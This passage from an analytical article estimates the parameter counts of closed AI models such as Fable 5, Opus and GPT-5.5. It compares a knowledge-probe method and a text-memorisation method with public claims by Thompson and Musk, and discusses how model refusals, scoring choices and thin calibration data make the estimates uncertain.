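| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 5.3 trillion | 1.7–17.1 trillion |
| Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
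| Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 0.77 trillion | 0.24–2.5 trillion |
| Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | 0.74 trillion | 0.23–2.4 trillion |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

Fable 5 scored 5.4 points more than Opus 4.6, the newest Opus when the draft leaked. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, that difference implies Fable is about 2.2 times as large (10^(5.4/15.9)). Nearly all of its lead comes from the three hardest tiers. On the sixth tier, Fable scored 60 percent and Opus 38 percent.

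The comparison uses Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, which is fair because *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5's reasoning is always on. With reasoning off, Opus 4.6 scored 73.5 percent, which would make the ratio 2.8.

The ratio fits the draft's description of a tier "larger" than Opus, but it is very uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 90 percent band for the ratio would run from about 0.4 to 11, so Fable could be the smaller model. Errors that affect all Claude models alike, such as those from Anthropic's choice of training text, would cancel and narrow the band. But Claude models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, and the error from those differences doesn't cancel.

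### Why refusals lower the estimates

Taken literally, the table implies two unlikely things: that Opus shrank by 85 percent between versions 4.6 and 4.8, and that Fable 5 is about fifteen times as large as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling at half the price. Li attributes the falling Opus scores to newer versions declining to answer more often.

The results from the fifth tier support this. With reasoning off, Opus 4.6 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and 7 percent wrongly, so it declined about 16 percent. Opus 4.8 answered 41 percent correctly and 4 percent wrongly, and declined about 55 percent. Its score fell because it declined more questions. If it had known less and kept guessing as before, its wrong answers would have increased.

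This doesn't show how many of the answers Opus 4.8 knew. A model that says "I don't know" may not know, but a model that knows the answer and declines to give it gets the same score. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often decline as lower bounds.

Fable 5 declined about a quarter of the questions in the sixth tier and 60 percent in the seventh. To reach the 87.8 percent that the formula predicts for ten trillion parameters, it would have had to answer correctly well over half of all the questions it declined. That share is high but not unreasonable, since Fable was right on about four-fifths of the sixth-tier questions it attempted and half of the seventh-tier ones. If it had done as well on the questions it declined, it would have scored about 88 percent.

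This calculation overstates the support for the ten-trillion figure for two reasons. Models tend to decline the questions they are least sure of, so Fable would probably have done worse on those than on the ones it answered. The open models behind the formula also declined some questions, and correcting their scores in the same way would raise the score expected at every size.

Fable's safeguards could also have lowered its score by sending some questions to Opus 4.8, which declines to answer far more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable or a weaker model had answered. The effect on Li's test was probably small, since few questions about founding dates and rivers should set off filters for cyberattacks or biological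 weapons.

### Earlier estimates were much higher

The first version of Li's paper, released in April, estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, and these figures spread on Twitter. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

The first was in the scoring. At the time, Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed wildly could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess the most, and flattened the line. On a flatter line, a small advantage in score corresponds to a much larger advantage in size, so the size estimates for the best models rose sharply.

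The second problem was that 131 of the questions, over 9 percent, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 5.3 trillion parameters to 1.4 trillion, and the estimates for the best closed models other than Gemini to around 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider their own numbers reliable either. They thought the underlying idea was sound, but took the size of the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to choices like these.

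Li agreed in a reply under their post. He said he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without any review. When he tried other combinations of settings, his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

The estimates for Fable 5 come from the July revision, in which Li removed the penalty for wrong answers, cleaned up the questions and reported bands. Removing the penalty also settles the question of negative scores. These changes are improvements, but the estimates are still unstable. With no penalty, GPT-5.5 was estimated at 7.6 trillion parameters in Li's reply and 4.7 trillion in the revision.

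The revision also shows what happens to Fable 5 if the penalty returns. The bands below apply Li's error factor for each setting.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Fable 5 | 90 percent band | Opus 4.7, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.25 | 4.3 trillion | 1.6–11.4 trillion | 0.76 trillion |
| 0.5 | 4.9 trillion | 1.8–13.0 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
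| 1 | 4.8 trillion | 1.8–12.9 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 5.8 trillion | 1.9–17.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

A penalty raises the estimates for Claude because Claude models decline to answer some questions where other models guess. But in the rows with a penalty, negative tier scores are again raised to zero, which inflated the April figures. Li published no estimates for Fable without that step. With a one-point penalty, leaving the negative scores unchanged reduces the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.9 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The higher figures for Fable therefore deserve less weight than the first row.

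Fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models has a smaller effect, raising the estimate for Fable from 3.5 to 4.0 trillion parameters. Li kept the combined line because the mixture-of-experts line was no better at estimating the sizes of open models.

### Few models to calibrate against

Li counts only two calibration points for the line above one trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion and the Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 models at about one trillion. There are none beyond 1.6 trillion. Li warns that the real uncertainty for models of this size is wider than the factor of 3.2.

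The larger of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows how far off a single estimate can be. It has the same number of parameters with reasoning on or off, but its score implies 2.2 trillion with reasoning on, which is fairly close, and 181 billion with reasoning off, about a ninth of the true number.

Estimates can also be far too high. The formula puts DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1.5 trillion parameters because it scored 74.8 percent, almost the same as Opus 4.6, but it has only 284 billion. If DeepSeek can fit that much knowledge into such a small model, Anthropic might be able to as well. Li calls the estimates "effective" capacity for this reason. The estimate for Fable is the size of a typical open model that knows as much, and Fable could be smaller if Anthropic trained it unusually well on obscure facts.

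The Grok models made by Elon Musk's company xAI provide another check on Li's method. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a model with three trillion parameters. Li estimates 2.1 trillion for Grok-3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok-4. These estimates are good for closed models larger than any in the calibration set, but they amount to little more than one test because the two models share a base. If Li's method underestimated Fable 5 to the same degree, Fable 5 would have about five trillion parameters.

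### Memorised books

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested models' recall of famous texts rather than obscure facts. Nikolić gave models short fragments of 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Practically every model's training data includes these texts, so differences in recall should depend mostly on size.

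The fragments were 4 to 24 words long, and each model answered 123,000 prompts. Nikolić also used four obscure recent texts to measure how well each model predicts words it hasn't memorised. The tests produced 444 accuracy figures per model, which principal component analysis reduced to the single number that best separates the models. On 19 open dense models, that number tracked size closely, with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić estimated each model's size from a fit to the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

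The method is less precise for mixtures of experts. Closed models may be mixtures, so Nikolić reports only lower bounds for their sizes. Each bound is either half the estimated size or the size of the largest open dense model that the closed model clearly beats at recalling the texts, whichever is larger.

| Model | Lower bound | Estimate before halving |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion |
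| Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 563 billion |
| Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 572 billion |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 99 billion |
| Haiku 3.5 | 35 billion | 51 billion |

Both Sonnet bounds are exactly 405 billion parameters because that is the size of the largest dense model in the comparison. The bounds might have been higher if the comparison had included a larger one.

The true sizes could be much larger than the bounds. Nikolić checked the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and no bound exceeded the model's real size, but the bounds ranged from 11 to 86 percent of it. Two models with a trillion parameters each got bounds of 405 billion and 111 billion. If the bound for Opus 4.6 is also between 11 and 86 percent of its real size, the model has between 0.5 and 3.9 trillion parameters, which overlaps heavily with Li's band of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. Sixteen models are too few to treat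 the percentage range as a firm limit.

Li's score fell by 7 points from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, while Nikolić's bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters. Nikolić attributes the fall to stricter refusal policies. Refusals affect Nikolić's test less, since a model is unlikely to refuse to continue a line of *Hamlet*.

Nikolić has no result for Fable 5 or any other Mythos-class model. The method requires testers to switch off reasoning, because a model that can think before answering may recover words it hasn't memorised. Fable 5's reasoning is always on, so the method in its present form can't be applied to it.

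### Five trillion for Opus

Two well-known outsiders have put Opus at about five trillion parameters, several times Li's estimate. Alan Thompson, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave his estimate on 5 February 2026, within hours of the release of Opus 4.6. He called it an initial estimate for a mixture-of-experts model (Thompson, 2026, *Special edition*) and based it on the price of Opus, the prices and sizes of similar models, and his estimates of Anthropic's chip supply and number of users.

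Thompson gives no calculation that others could check, and price is weak evidence of size. His reference points also include Musk's figures for Grok, such as six trillion parameters for Grok-5.

In April 2026 Musk said that Sonnet had one trillion parameters and Opus five trillion, and that he was training a ten-trillion-parameter model of his own. He is in a position to know the size of his own model, but Anthropic is a competitor that keeps the sizes of its models secret. He may have heard the Claude figures from people in the industry, or repeated public estimates such as Thompson's. Thompson had also relied on Musk's earlier figures, so their agreement on five trillion is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

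Musk's figure for Sonnet fits Li's estimate of 0.77 trillion for Sonnet 4.6. Five trillion, his figure for Opus, is possible for Opus 4.6, but one or two trillion fits the measurements better. Five trillion is only just inside Li's band for Opus 4.6, and it would make Nikolić's lower bound less than 9 percent of the true size, a bigger shortfall than for any of the 16 open models. Musk's figures also make Opus five times as large as Sonnet, whereas Li's estimates for the 4.6 versions give a ratio of about 2 and Nikolić's give about 1.5.

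### Testing the ten-trillion figure

Ten trillion is inside Li's 90 percent band for Fable 5, but near the top. The spread in Li's data amounts to a standard deviation of about 4.9 points in the score. Fable scored 7.3 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations, below what the formula predicts for ten trillion parameters. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 7 percent of models that size would score as low as Fable did.

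That isn't enough to rule out the ten-trillion figure. Fable's score is about three times as likely from a model with 3.5 trillion parameters as from one with ten trillion. Someone who had thought the two sizes equally plausible should now favour the smaller by about three to one, or by less after allowing for refusals and the lack of calibration models above 1.6 trillion parameters.

The best case for ten trillion parameters starts from Thompson and Musk's figure of five trillion for Opus. If they are right, and Li is right that Fable 5 is 2.2 times as large as Opus 4.6, then Fable 5 has about 11 trillion. The figure for Opus is the weak step, because the measurements indicate a smaller model. Someone could also have arrived at ten trillion in March without inside information by doubling Thompson's estimate for Opus, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

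The measurements therefore neither confirm nor rule out ten trillion parameters for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though a total of two to six trillion is more likely. Neither Li nor Nikolić has published a measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, the model the March claim was about.
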